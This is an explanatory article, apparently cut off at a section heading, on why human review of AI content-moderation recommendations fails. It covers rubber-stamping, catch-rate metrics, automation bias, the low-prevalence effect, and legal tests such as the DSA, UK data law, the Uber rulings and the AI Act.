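# How human review of AI content moderation fails: rubber-stamping, dependence on one moderator, and memory in place of records

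## How moderation with AI recommendations and a human decision-maker works

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts an online service keeps, restricts or removes under its rules. Large services receive far more material than their staff could read, and most of them now use artificial intelligence for part of the job. In one common arrangement, an AI system recommends an action for a post or account (keep, remove, restrict or ban) and a human moderator, who may be a paid worker or a volunteer, decides. The moderator has final authority, meaning that their decision takes effect whatever the AI recommended.

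Having a person decide on AI recommendations is meant to combine the speed of software with human judgment. How well this works in practice depends on where in the process the person can change what happens to a post, and there are fewer such places than one might expect.

### One post, from report to training data

Suppose a user posts a self-deprecating joke containing a slur for a group they belong to. Another user reports it, or a classifier flags it. A classifier is a program trained on past examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. On Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human review team (Meta, 2022). No moderator has seen the joke at this stage. People have influenced the outcome only by writing the rule, training the model and choosing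 the score above which the system acts on its own.

Work done on the software before a moderator sees a post can matter more than anything the moderator does later. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper by the Oversight Board, the independent body that examines how Meta enforces its rules, gives an example. A classifier trained to find nudity had removed an Instagram picture about breast cancer symptoms, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved how its software detects such context. In 30 days of early 2023, the change helped send an additional 2,500 posts to human review that the older system would have removed outright.

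If the joke goes to human review, it waits in a queue. Meta orders its queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A self-deprecating joke with few readers may therefore wait a long time, and it stays either visible or hidden until someone reviews it. Meta's moderators used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless, but software now settles some of those reports without human review.

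The main opportunity to change the outcome comes when a moderator opens the case. Meta's *How review teams work* describes giving each moderator a queue of posts to judge one by one, and routing the harder ones to people with the right language and subject knowledge. Its example resembles the joke above. One person may use a slur as hate speech and another as self-empowerment, so Meta may show the moderator background on the word. If the AI recommended removal and the moderator keeps the post, that decision is an override. A moderator who is unsure can escalate the case to a specialist, who can also change the outcome.

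The decision then takes effect, and the user usually receives a notice. The European Commission explains that under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a service that removes or restricts a post must send its author a "statement of reasons" citing the law or term of service behind the decision. These notices can leave it unclear what part a person played. The Commission's *Statement of reason details* for one text post from May 2026 reproduces the platform's explanation, which includes the sentence "We have used automated measures in making this decision." On its own, that wording could describe either a removal by software alone or a removal by a person who followed a recommendation.

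An appeal gives people another chance to correct the result. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026), users filed 165 million appeals with platforms in the first two years of the DSA, and platforms reversed about 50 million decisions, or 30%. Users can also go to dispute bodies outside the platform. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports just over 1,800 such cases, with platforms losing 52% of those resolved. Users choose which decisions to contest, and presumably contest doubtful ones more often, so neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole. A person may not hear every appeal. At Meta, which is moving toward what it calls AI-first enforcement, people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*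 (2026).

Finally, the decision may become training data. Meta trains its software on every decision its moderators make, so a ruling on the joke will slightly shift the recommendations on later jokes like it. Meta also uses moderators' judgments to estimate how common certain kinds of content are. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training and new workflows for moderators, which changed how they labeled the samples used for the estimate.

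### Who acts first: three arrangements

Reddit's Rules Hub, which opened to new communities in August 2026, has a menu with three ways to divide the work between AI and moderators. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), a large language model judges whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule. The community's moderators write the rules, can test them on old posts, and choose in advance what happens when the model finds a violation.

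If they choose automatic removal, the AI removes the post on its own, and a person looks at it only if its author complains or a moderator happens to read the logs. If they choose to filter, Reddit hides the post at once, and a moderator later confirms the removal or restores the post. If they choose to send the post to the queue, the AI recommends an action and a person decides.

Under automatic removal and filtering, the AI's judgment stands until a person reverses it, while a flagged post in the queue stays up until a moderator acts. Large platforms typically mix these approaches, using one for spam and another for, say, bullying. The queue, where the AI recommends and a person decides, is the only one in which a person approves every removal before it takes effect. Promises of human control mostly depend on it, but it is also where a moderator who has stopped checking is hardest to distinguish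 from one who still checks.

### Paid staff and volunteers

Moderators' working conditions vary widely. On large platforms, they work in shifts through an assigned queue, and their employer, often an outside contractor, typically sets targets for speed and accuracy. Meta says it has more than 15,000 reviewers, who together cover over 80 languages and often specialize in a policy area or region. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator interviewed in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), said moderators have to find and remove material including pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm.

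The other end of the range is a forum that a few volunteers run in their spare time. Reddit relies on volunteers for most day-to-day moderation, and it has more than 100,000 communities and 130 million daily visitors, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). A small forum may have three moderators, one of whom is awake when trouble starts. Nobody times them, and they often wrote the rules they enforce and know the regular members by name, which helps with a joke like the one above. But they may have no specialist to ask and no colleague who checks their work. AI tools are now reaching these forums too. Moderators from more than 700 communities tested Rules Hub before August 2026, though Reddit has said that it is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

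### How much is automated, and how many people remain

The broadest count comes from the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, to which online platforms must submit their statements of reasons. In early September 2026, it showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, and the platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The total includes online shops as well as social media. It covers only restrictions, so it omits cases where a moderator wrongly leaves a harmful post up.

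The evidence on social media is uneven, and some of it is hard to believe. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyzed 630 million statements that eight platforms submitted for July to December 2025 and compared them with the platforms' transparency reports for the same months.

| Platform | What its statements of reasons indicate | What sits badly with that |
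|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% of decisions fully automated | Little; its transparency report gives a similar share |
| Pinterest | 99% of decisions partly automated, after detection by people | Its transparency report puts fully automated action very high |
| Facebook and Instagram | No decision fully automated | Meta's transparency reports describe extensive automation |
| X | Almost no automation at all | X took nearly all of these decisions on the day the post appeared |

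Trujillo and colleagues call X's figures implausible and suspect that platforms interpret "solely", "partially" and "not" automated in different ways. A decision in which the AI recommends and a person decides should count as "partially automated", but platforms do not use that category consistently, so the public data give no reliable figure for how many moderation decisions people make on an AI recommendation.

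TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by automated means without human review, according to the company's DSA disclosure (Social Media Today, 2026). That leaves about 6 million removals in which a person took part. The company had 3,738 moderators for the EU, 64 more than in its previous report but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it had in October 2024. Elton notes that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection, but a person may still decide whether to remove a video that software detects.

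TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation in the second half of 2025, so by its own count about one automated action in forty was wrong. If that rate held for the next six months, more than 2 million of the roughly 98 million automated removals would be mistakes.

Few observers now expect the share of automation to fall. In April 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the automated moderation that platforms adopted during the pandemic must be temporary. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the same group in July 2026, describes automated moderation as permanent.

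### Four measures of a moderator's work

Precision describes the AI. It does not tell anyone how often a moderator corrects the AI, which takes a different set of measures. Suppose an AI system issues 100 recommendations, each either to keep or to remove a post, and 90 of them are correct. A moderator then decides every case:

| | Moderator follows the recommendation | Moderator overrides it | Total |
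|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Recommendation wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

An override is a decision that differs from the AI recommendation. This moderator made 7 overrides. The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, here (87 + 6) / 100, or 93%. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the moderator overrides, here 4 / 10, or 40%. The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that the moderator overrides, here 3 / 90, or 3.3%.

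When there are only two possible actions, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects an error and overriding a correct one creates an error. This moderator corrected four errors and created three, so nine of the hundred final decisions were wrong, compared with ten if the AI had acted alone.

The agreement rate is the easiest of these figures to obtain, because it requires no knowledge of the right answers, but it is also the least informative. It would have been 93% whether the moderator had overridden 7 wrong recommendations, for a catch rate of 70%, or 7 correct ones, for a catch rate of zero.

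Measuring the catch rate and the false override rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and people disagree about that for some posts. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied cases on which Reddit moderators disagreed. Almost half of these cases involved an automated decision, and they were inherently harder to judge than undisputed ones, even for state-of-the-art language models. A catch rate is therefore most trustworthy on posts where experienced moderators would agree, which may not include the self-directed slur.

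### Three failures that leave the process running

The arrangement can fail if the moderator rubber-stamps recommendations, approving them without an examination that could have led to a different decision. It can also fail if it depends on one moderator with no substitute. That moderator is a single point of failure, because their absence or error can stop or corrupt the whole process. Finally, it can fail if past decisions and the reasons for them exist only in someone's memory, with no case record for others to consult. A case record states what the post was, what the AI recommended, and who decided what, when and why.

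These failures don't necessarily slow moderation down. A moderator who approves every AI recommendation clears the queue faster than one who reads each case. A forum that relies on one tireless volunteer can look well run until that volunteer falls ill. A moderator with a good memory answers questions about old cases faster than a colleague who has to look them up. Posts still come down and notices still go out, so anyone who judges the process by the number of cases it closes will miss these problems.

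## What rubber-stamping is, and how it differs from justified agreement

A moderator rubber-stamps a recommendation when they approve it without an examination that could have changed the decision. Whether an approval is rubber-stamping therefore depends on what the moderator would have done if the recommendation had been wrong, not on how often the moderator and the AI agree or whether this recommendation was right.

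In the earlier example of the self-deprecating joke with the slur, suppose the AI recommends keeping the post and a moderator approves within two seconds. The decision is correct, but the approval is a rubber stamp if the moderator would have approved a recommendation to remove the joke just as quickly. In that case, the user kept the post only because the AI was right. A moderator agrees for their own reasons if they read the joke, recognized that the user was referring to themselves, and would have refused to remove it.

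A single approval doesn't show what the moderator would have done if the AI had recommended something different. Over many cases, the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations the moderator rejects) gives an estimate, because wrong recommendations are the cases where examining the post should change the outcome.

### Three moderators and the same thousand recommendations

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations to keep or remove posts, and 50 of them are wrong. Moderator A reads the posts and overrides 40 of the wrong recommendations, along with 10 correct ones. Moderator B overrides 50 recommendations picked at random. Moderator C approves all 1,000.

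| | A | B (on average) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, of 50 | 40 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations overridden, of 950 | 10 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| False override rate | 1.1% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 95 | 50 |
| Final accuracy | 98% | 90.5% | 95% |

A supervisor who saw only the agreement rates could not tell A from B, although B ends up with almost five times as many wrong decisions. B never looked at the posts, so B's 950 approvals are rubber stamps as much as C's are, but the 50 overrides make this harder to see.

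B also does worse than C, who does no work. When 95% of recommendations are correct, a random override reverses a correct one 19 times out of 20. A platform that distrusted high agreement and told its moderators to override more often might therefore get more moderators like B and worse decisions.

A moderator improves on the AI only by removing more errors than they add. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Per recommendation, the moderator removes *e* × *c* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. The moderator therefore helps only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 19 when 5% of recommendations are wrong. A's catch rate is 76 times A's false override rate, well above that threshold.

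The required ratio rises as the AI improves. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, the ratio would be 99, and A, with unchanged rates, would correct about 8 errors per 1,000 cases and create about 10. In practice A's rates would probably change, perhaps for the worse if the remaining errors were subtle. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. A platform that considers a missed death threat much worse than a wrongly removed joke would accept some extra false overrides to catch the threat.

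### Trust, bias and missing means

C's record may reflect reasonable trust in an accurate system if the AI is right 95% of the time, or 99.9%. A team may find that its AI almost never errs on links to known spam sites and conclude that checking those cases wastes time. The software is then in effect making the decision, and the team could let it act alone, tell users so and move its moderators to posts where they can help. But the AI's accuracy does not justify telling users that a person examined their post when nobody did.

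Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it, is one cause of rubber-stamping. A biased moderator may spend a minute on a post and still read every ambiguous word the way the recommendation suggests. A moderator without this bias can also rubber-stamp, for example by approving the AI's recommendations in bulk to meet a quota while doubting half of them.

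A moderator may also lack the means to disagree. Some cannot see the conversation around a post or don't read its language well, and others need a manager's permission to override. Read literally, the definition covers a moderator with no power to override, since no examination of theirs could have changed the decision. But it is better to keep the term for moderators who had the means to disagree and did not use them. The effect on the user whose post is removed is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Telling a rubber-stamper to read more carefully might work, but it won't help a moderator who cannot see the conversation.

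### Hard cases

A moderator who studies every post closely may still never have overridden the AI. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the moderator would catch 80% of those, as A does, each case has a 4% chance of producing a justified override. Twenty cases in a row without one would happen 44% of the time, but a hundred in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. If only one recommendation in a thousand were wrong, the moderator would have about a 45% chance of agreeing a thousand times in a row.

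So a moderator who always agrees with the AI may be a good moderator working with an excellent AI, or may be one whose close reading never affects the decision. The two would look the same to a supervisor, and they would decide differently only when the AI made a mistake that the good moderator could recognize.

A moderator who examines only low-confidence cases is harder to classify. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each recommendation, and moderators may be tempted to read those with low scores and approve the rest unread. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 recommendations have low scores and contain 40 of the 50 errors. A moderator who reviews those 200 as accurately as A would, and approves the other 800 unread, catches 32 errors, misses 18 and creates about 2. Final accuracy is 98%, the same as A's, with a fifth of the reading.

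The 800 unread approvals are rubber stamps, even though this looks like a sensible use of a moderator's time, because the definition applies to each approval and not to the moderator's work as a whole. Human review doesn't protect the 10 users whose cases the AI got wrong with high confidence, however good the overall figures are. A platform could honestly run its queue this way if it described those 800 decisions as automated.

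#### The father and the medical photos

The best-known case of human review failing to correct an AI system's mistake is less clear-cut than it seems. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software that detects previously unknown images of child abuse flagged them. According to The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a human moderator "would have reviewed" the photos to confirm that they met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Two days after taking the photos, the father, whom the newspaper calls Mark, found that Google had disabled his account.

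Mark filed an appeal and explained the infection. A few days later Google refused to restore the account and gave no further explanation. The San Francisco police investigated him and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google refused again when Mark appealed with the police report. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. A similar thing happened to a father in Houston, whom the police also cleared, and Google stood by both decisions.

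Google's account suggests that its reviewers did examine Mark's photos, so this may not have been rubber-stamping, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) blamed the company's "failed" human review. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, told The New York Times that reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in the photos, and that Google had consulted pediatricians so that reviewers would recognize medical conditions. If so, the reviewers made a mistake in a real examination, and a visible rash might have changed their decision. One missed error is weak evidence of rubber-stamping in any case, since even moderator A misses 10 out of 50. The reporter, who saw the photos, found the decision to flag them understandable without the context.

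The initial review therefore looks more like a lack of information, since nothing in a picture shows that a nurse asked for it. The appeals are more troubling, because by then Google had Mark's explanation, and later the police report. Lilley said a search of the account had also turned up an older video that Google considered problematic, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought was probably an innocent family moment. That video may be why the appeals failed, or the staff handling them may have confirmed the earlier decision without weighing anything new. Telling which happened would require Google's internal records, particularly on whether its reviewers ever restored an account after such an explanation.

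### Where the law draws the line

Several laws distinguish real human review from a formality, though legislators wrote only some of them with content moderation in mind. The most directly applicable is Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms to decide users' complaints about moderation decisions under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The rule would cover a complaint like Mark's if it concerned a post or account on an online platform in the EU today. It does not cover the original decision, which a platform may leave entirely to software, and the DSA exempts most micro and small companies, which probably include the operators of many small forums.

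The article does not specify how much the staff must do. An employee who approved hundreds of automatically drafted rejections an hour could arguably count as supervising them. Data protection law has gone further on this point.

#### The UK test

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) rewrote the rules on automated decisions about people. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They are part of the UK's general data protection law, which still has its European title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rules cover only significant decisions, meaning those with a legal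 or similarly significant effect on a person.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains how it interprets "meaningful" human review in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a guide to automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should examine the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the ability to influence the outcome and the authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. The ICO expects all of this for every decision about a person, before the decision takes effect. If a moderator confirmed an account suspension a day after it took effect, the review would presumably not meet this standard.

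These criteria exclude both rubber-stamping and review by a diligent moderator who lacks authority or information, so the two problems are treated as one for legal purposes. The ICO also considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient because they leave some decisions unchecked. By the same reasoning, the 800 unread approvals in the low-confidence example would count as solely automated, at least where the effect on the user was significant.

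The guidance is not final. The ICO published it as a draft on 31 March 2026, with consultation open until 29 May (ICO, 2026). *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The statutory test is in force regardless, and ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

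The law has no exception for content moderation, but most moderation decisions probably affect a person too little to qualify. Removing one joke is unlikely to be significant, while banning someone who earns a living from their account could well be, since the ICO lists effects on finances, employment and reputation among the things to consider. This is an inference, because the ICO's guidance has no example from moderation.

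Under UK law, a platform whose moderators rubber-stamp such bans must tell the user about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Rubber-stamping does not automatically break the law, but stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data such as a person's health or religion, which posts often reveal. A platform that wrongly believes its human review is meaningful may therefore fail to provide protections it owes.

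That mistake seems to be common in other fields. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the ICO studied more than 30 employers, many of whom described their recruitment software as merely supporting human decisions, and found that there was often no meaningful human involvement. Yet in a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organizations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The survey covers different organizations and uses of AI, so it doesn't contradict the ICO's findings, but those findings are a reason not to accept such answers without verifying them.

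#### The Uber rulings

The EU version of the law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is stricter in form. With some exceptions, it prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The European guidelines quoted in LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) require human intervention to be meaningful and more than a token gesture. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) adds that under those guidelines the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

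Dutch courts applied this standard to a process much like AI-assisted moderation. Uber's software flagged drivers for possible fraud, and two employees on a risk team then had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* reports that the district court accepted Uber's description of the process as evidence of meaningful human intervention. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. It considered the reviews not much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer.

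The two courts disagreed more about the evidence than about the standard. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal ruling, notes that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver before deciding whether to deactivate the account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the court found that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated. Uber had interviewed the fourth before deactivating the account, which made real human intervention plausible.

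An interview is good evidence because it can bring out facts the software never had, such as a nurse's request for photos. Override counts would be weaker evidence, because Uber could have shown the court the same 50 reversals per 1,000 cases whether it employed someone like moderator A or someone like moderator B.

The court ruled against the ride-hailing company Ola on the same day, and commentators often discuss the cases together. WageIndicator reports that the Ola drivers wanted access to their data and information about automated decisions, including a fraud probability score. Their case was not about deactivated accounts.

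Whether a decision counts as solely automated also affects what a company must explain. In these rulings, the court limited the right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions, so a company that can show a real human review has less to disclose. Metikoš objects that people have an interest in an explanation even when a person makes the final decision, if an algorithm played a crucial part in it. The EU's Court of Justice has since held, in a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An AI recommendation that moderators nearly always follow might qualify on similar grounds, though the case concerned lending.

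Article 22 can apply directly to a platform that bans an account if the consequences are serious enough. The Uber rulings apply only by analogy because they concerned suspected fraud and people's work. So does the fine of almost €825 million that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the case, gives the reason in *Automated decisions* (2026) as a "complete absence of human intervention", so the fine does not establish how much review is enough. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber said its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal.

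#### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to stay aware of their own automation bias, particularly when the system provides recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to disregard or override the output.

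This closely describes a moderator's situation, but it applies only by analogy, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation. Even where the article applies, its requirements cover the design of the system and the position of the person overseeing it. They don't set a minimum share of errors that the person must catch, and a moderator who is fully aware of automation bias may still approve a wrong recommendation.

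## Why moderators come to accept what the AI recommends

A moderator who understands automation bias can still approve a wrong recommendation, because some of the reasons people agree have little to do with trusting the AI. Approving may take less work than overriding, or errors may be so rare that the moderator stops expecting any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes from a review of the research that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

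The bias can lead a moderator to act wrongly or to do nothing when they should act. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls these errors of commission and omission. A moderator who follows the AI's recommendation to remove a harmless joke makes an error of commission, while one who follows its recommendation to leave up a death threat makes an error of omission.

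### The recommendation as a starting point

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially if it is plausible. A moderator who sees "remove: hate speech" next to a joke may first look for what makes the joke hateful, and may leave it up only if something in the post clearly contradicts the label.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much a language model's suggestions change people's answers on a task with no single right answer. The 410 participants, crowd workers paid to do small online tasks, produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, they labeled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the Covid-19 pandemic, choosing from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them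 chose it.

One group saw only the excerpts. The others also saw the labels that GPT-4 suggested, either as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. The researchers then calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that people had also applied:

| People who had to apply the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
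| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, in the group whose form already had the suggestions highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them.

People who saw GPT-4's suggested labels spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those who worked alone, although they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how good the suggestions were. They were also no more likely to fail checks of basic understanding. They apparently read the excerpts and still ended up close to the model's answers, so a supervisor who timed them would have seen no sign of rubber-stamping.

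GPT-4's suggestions changed which labels annotators chose. When annotators worked alone, they gave 4 excerpts the label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, but they gave it to 19 when they saw a list of GPT-4's suggestions. This doesn't prove that they accepted errors. Even without AI, they agreed with one another only to a low or moderate degree, and some of the suggestions may have improved their labels.

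They also made the model look much better. Researchers often score a labeling model with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision here is the share of the model's labels that people also applied, and recall is the share of people's labels that the model also applied. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

Suppose people who haven't seen the model's labels apply a label to 20 excerpts and the model applies it to 30, with 12 in common. Precision is 0.4 (12/30), recall is 0.6 (12/20), and F1 is 0.48. If people who have seen the model's labels instead apply the label to 30 excerpts, including 24 of the model's 30, F1 rises to 0.8 even though the model is the same.

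Similarly, in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's average F1 score was .47 when measured against the answers of people who had worked alone, and .79 when measured against those of people who had seen its suggestions. The score of another model, Llama 3.1, rose from .44 to .79. A platform would overrate its AI in the same way if it measured accuracy against the decisions of moderators who had seen the AI's recommendations. And if it trained the AI on those decisions, as Meta does with its moderators' decisions, the AI could learn to repeat its own mistakes.

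#### When the suggestion corrects a bias

Being swayed by a suggestion isn't always bad, since it may replace a worse influence. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between consumers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Half worked alone, and half saw suggestions that they believed came from AI. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, using verdicts and reasons from Dianping's crowd moderators, so the advice was probably fairly good.

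The researchers also added a cue, such as a threat or an offer of compensation, to some of the disputes without changing the core facts. Among people who worked alone, five of the ten cues shifted support toward the merchant: citing a rule, threatening consequences, offering compensation, using expert language and writing at greater length. The suggestions weakened four of these effects, most clearly the effect of threats.

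But the suggestions strengthened the effect of citing a rule. They also introduced a new bias, as people trusted statements more if they contained a link, even though the links led to no content. One participant found citations more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", but the AI had not verified them. The experiment had only 25 people in each group and included no deliberately wrong suggestions. It shows that advice can reduce bias, but not how often people would catch bad advice.

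### The extra work of disagreeing

Approving a recommendation may take one click, while overriding it may require the moderator to choose a rule, write an explanation or ask a manager. The extra work gives an unsure moderator a reason to approve the recommendation regardless of what the post contains.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how extra work affected 2,784 crowd workers. Each checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and knew which were wrong. Some participants only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while others also had to correct them.

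Participants who had to enter the right figure accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the researchers found no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have discouraged mistaken objections as well as justified ones.

Four of the seven figures were wrong in the part of the test that counted toward these results. Errors are presumably much rarer in most moderation queues, so requiring extra work to override the AI would look even better on overall accuracy there, because moderators would have many more correct recommendations to leave alone. But the few users whose posts the AI had misjudged would be worse off.

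The share of errors people caught also depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures counted. Moderators probably face more errors of this last type, such as when an AI treats a self-directed slur as hate speech.

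### Trust after a run of correct recommendations

A moderator who has seen the AI get a hundred cases right has good reason to expect it to get the next one right. They may then check less carefully and miss more of the errors that would have lowered their trust, so the AI can seem more accurate than it is.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how much harm such a misjudgment could do. It assumes that the chance of noticing an error within *V* minutes of checking is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time needed to notice an error when there is one. If a moderator weighs checking time against the harm from missed errors, the best amount of checking grows with the logarithm of the error rate they expect. A moderator who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are will therefore cut their checking time by *κ* × ln 10, or about 2.3*κ*. If noticing an error takes 20 seconds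 on average, that is 46 fewer seconds per case. Ten times as many errors get through, provided the moderator still checks at all.

Lijo also ran an experiment on misplaced trust, using AI models as the reviewers. When Lijo understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Lijo points out that this is not direct evidence about people.

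The evidence is mixed on whether early experience with a system affects how people use it later. Bengio and colleagues say research shows a strong effect. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and found no meaningful effect on how participants handled the next seven, though three cases may be too few to build much trust. A moderator may see thousands of correct recommendations over several months, and neither result is much evidence of how that affects them.

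Some of Beck's participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, and their answers predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Those with more negative views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so making moderators more skeptical might not make them more accurate.

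### The low-prevalence effect

People looking for something rare are more likely to miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people's miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Experts are affected too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than six radiologists did when they later reviewed the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer.

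*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people are much less willing to report a target when targets are rare. It found no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other items, so rarity does not seem to make people worse at seeing the target. There were signs that small studies had exaggerated the drop in willingness.

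For a moderator reviewing AI recommendations, the rare target is a wrong recommendation. A simple model shows what a change in willingness could do to the catch rate. Suppose the moderator gets an impression of how wrong each recommendation looks. These impressions follow a bell curve, and for wrong recommendations they average two standard deviations higher than for correct ones. The moderator overrides when the impression passes some threshold. The threshold that leads to the fewest wrong decisions depends on how common errors are:

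| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The moderator is equally good at spotting errors in all three rows. When only 1% of recommendations are wrong, a moderator trying to minimize mistakes should let nine out of ten errors through, because overruling the AI on weaker suspicions would create more errors than it fixed. So a low catch rate doesn't prove that a moderator is lazy, at least if all mistakes count equally.

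It is uncertain how well these findings apply to moderation. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after each item whether they had been right, and moderators probably seldom get that feedback. The effect can even reverse when people classify items one at a time without feedback, because they start to count borderline examples as clear ones become rare. Moderation involves at least as much classification as search, so some moderators might treat milder posts as violations when real violations are rare.

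### Time targets and quality scores

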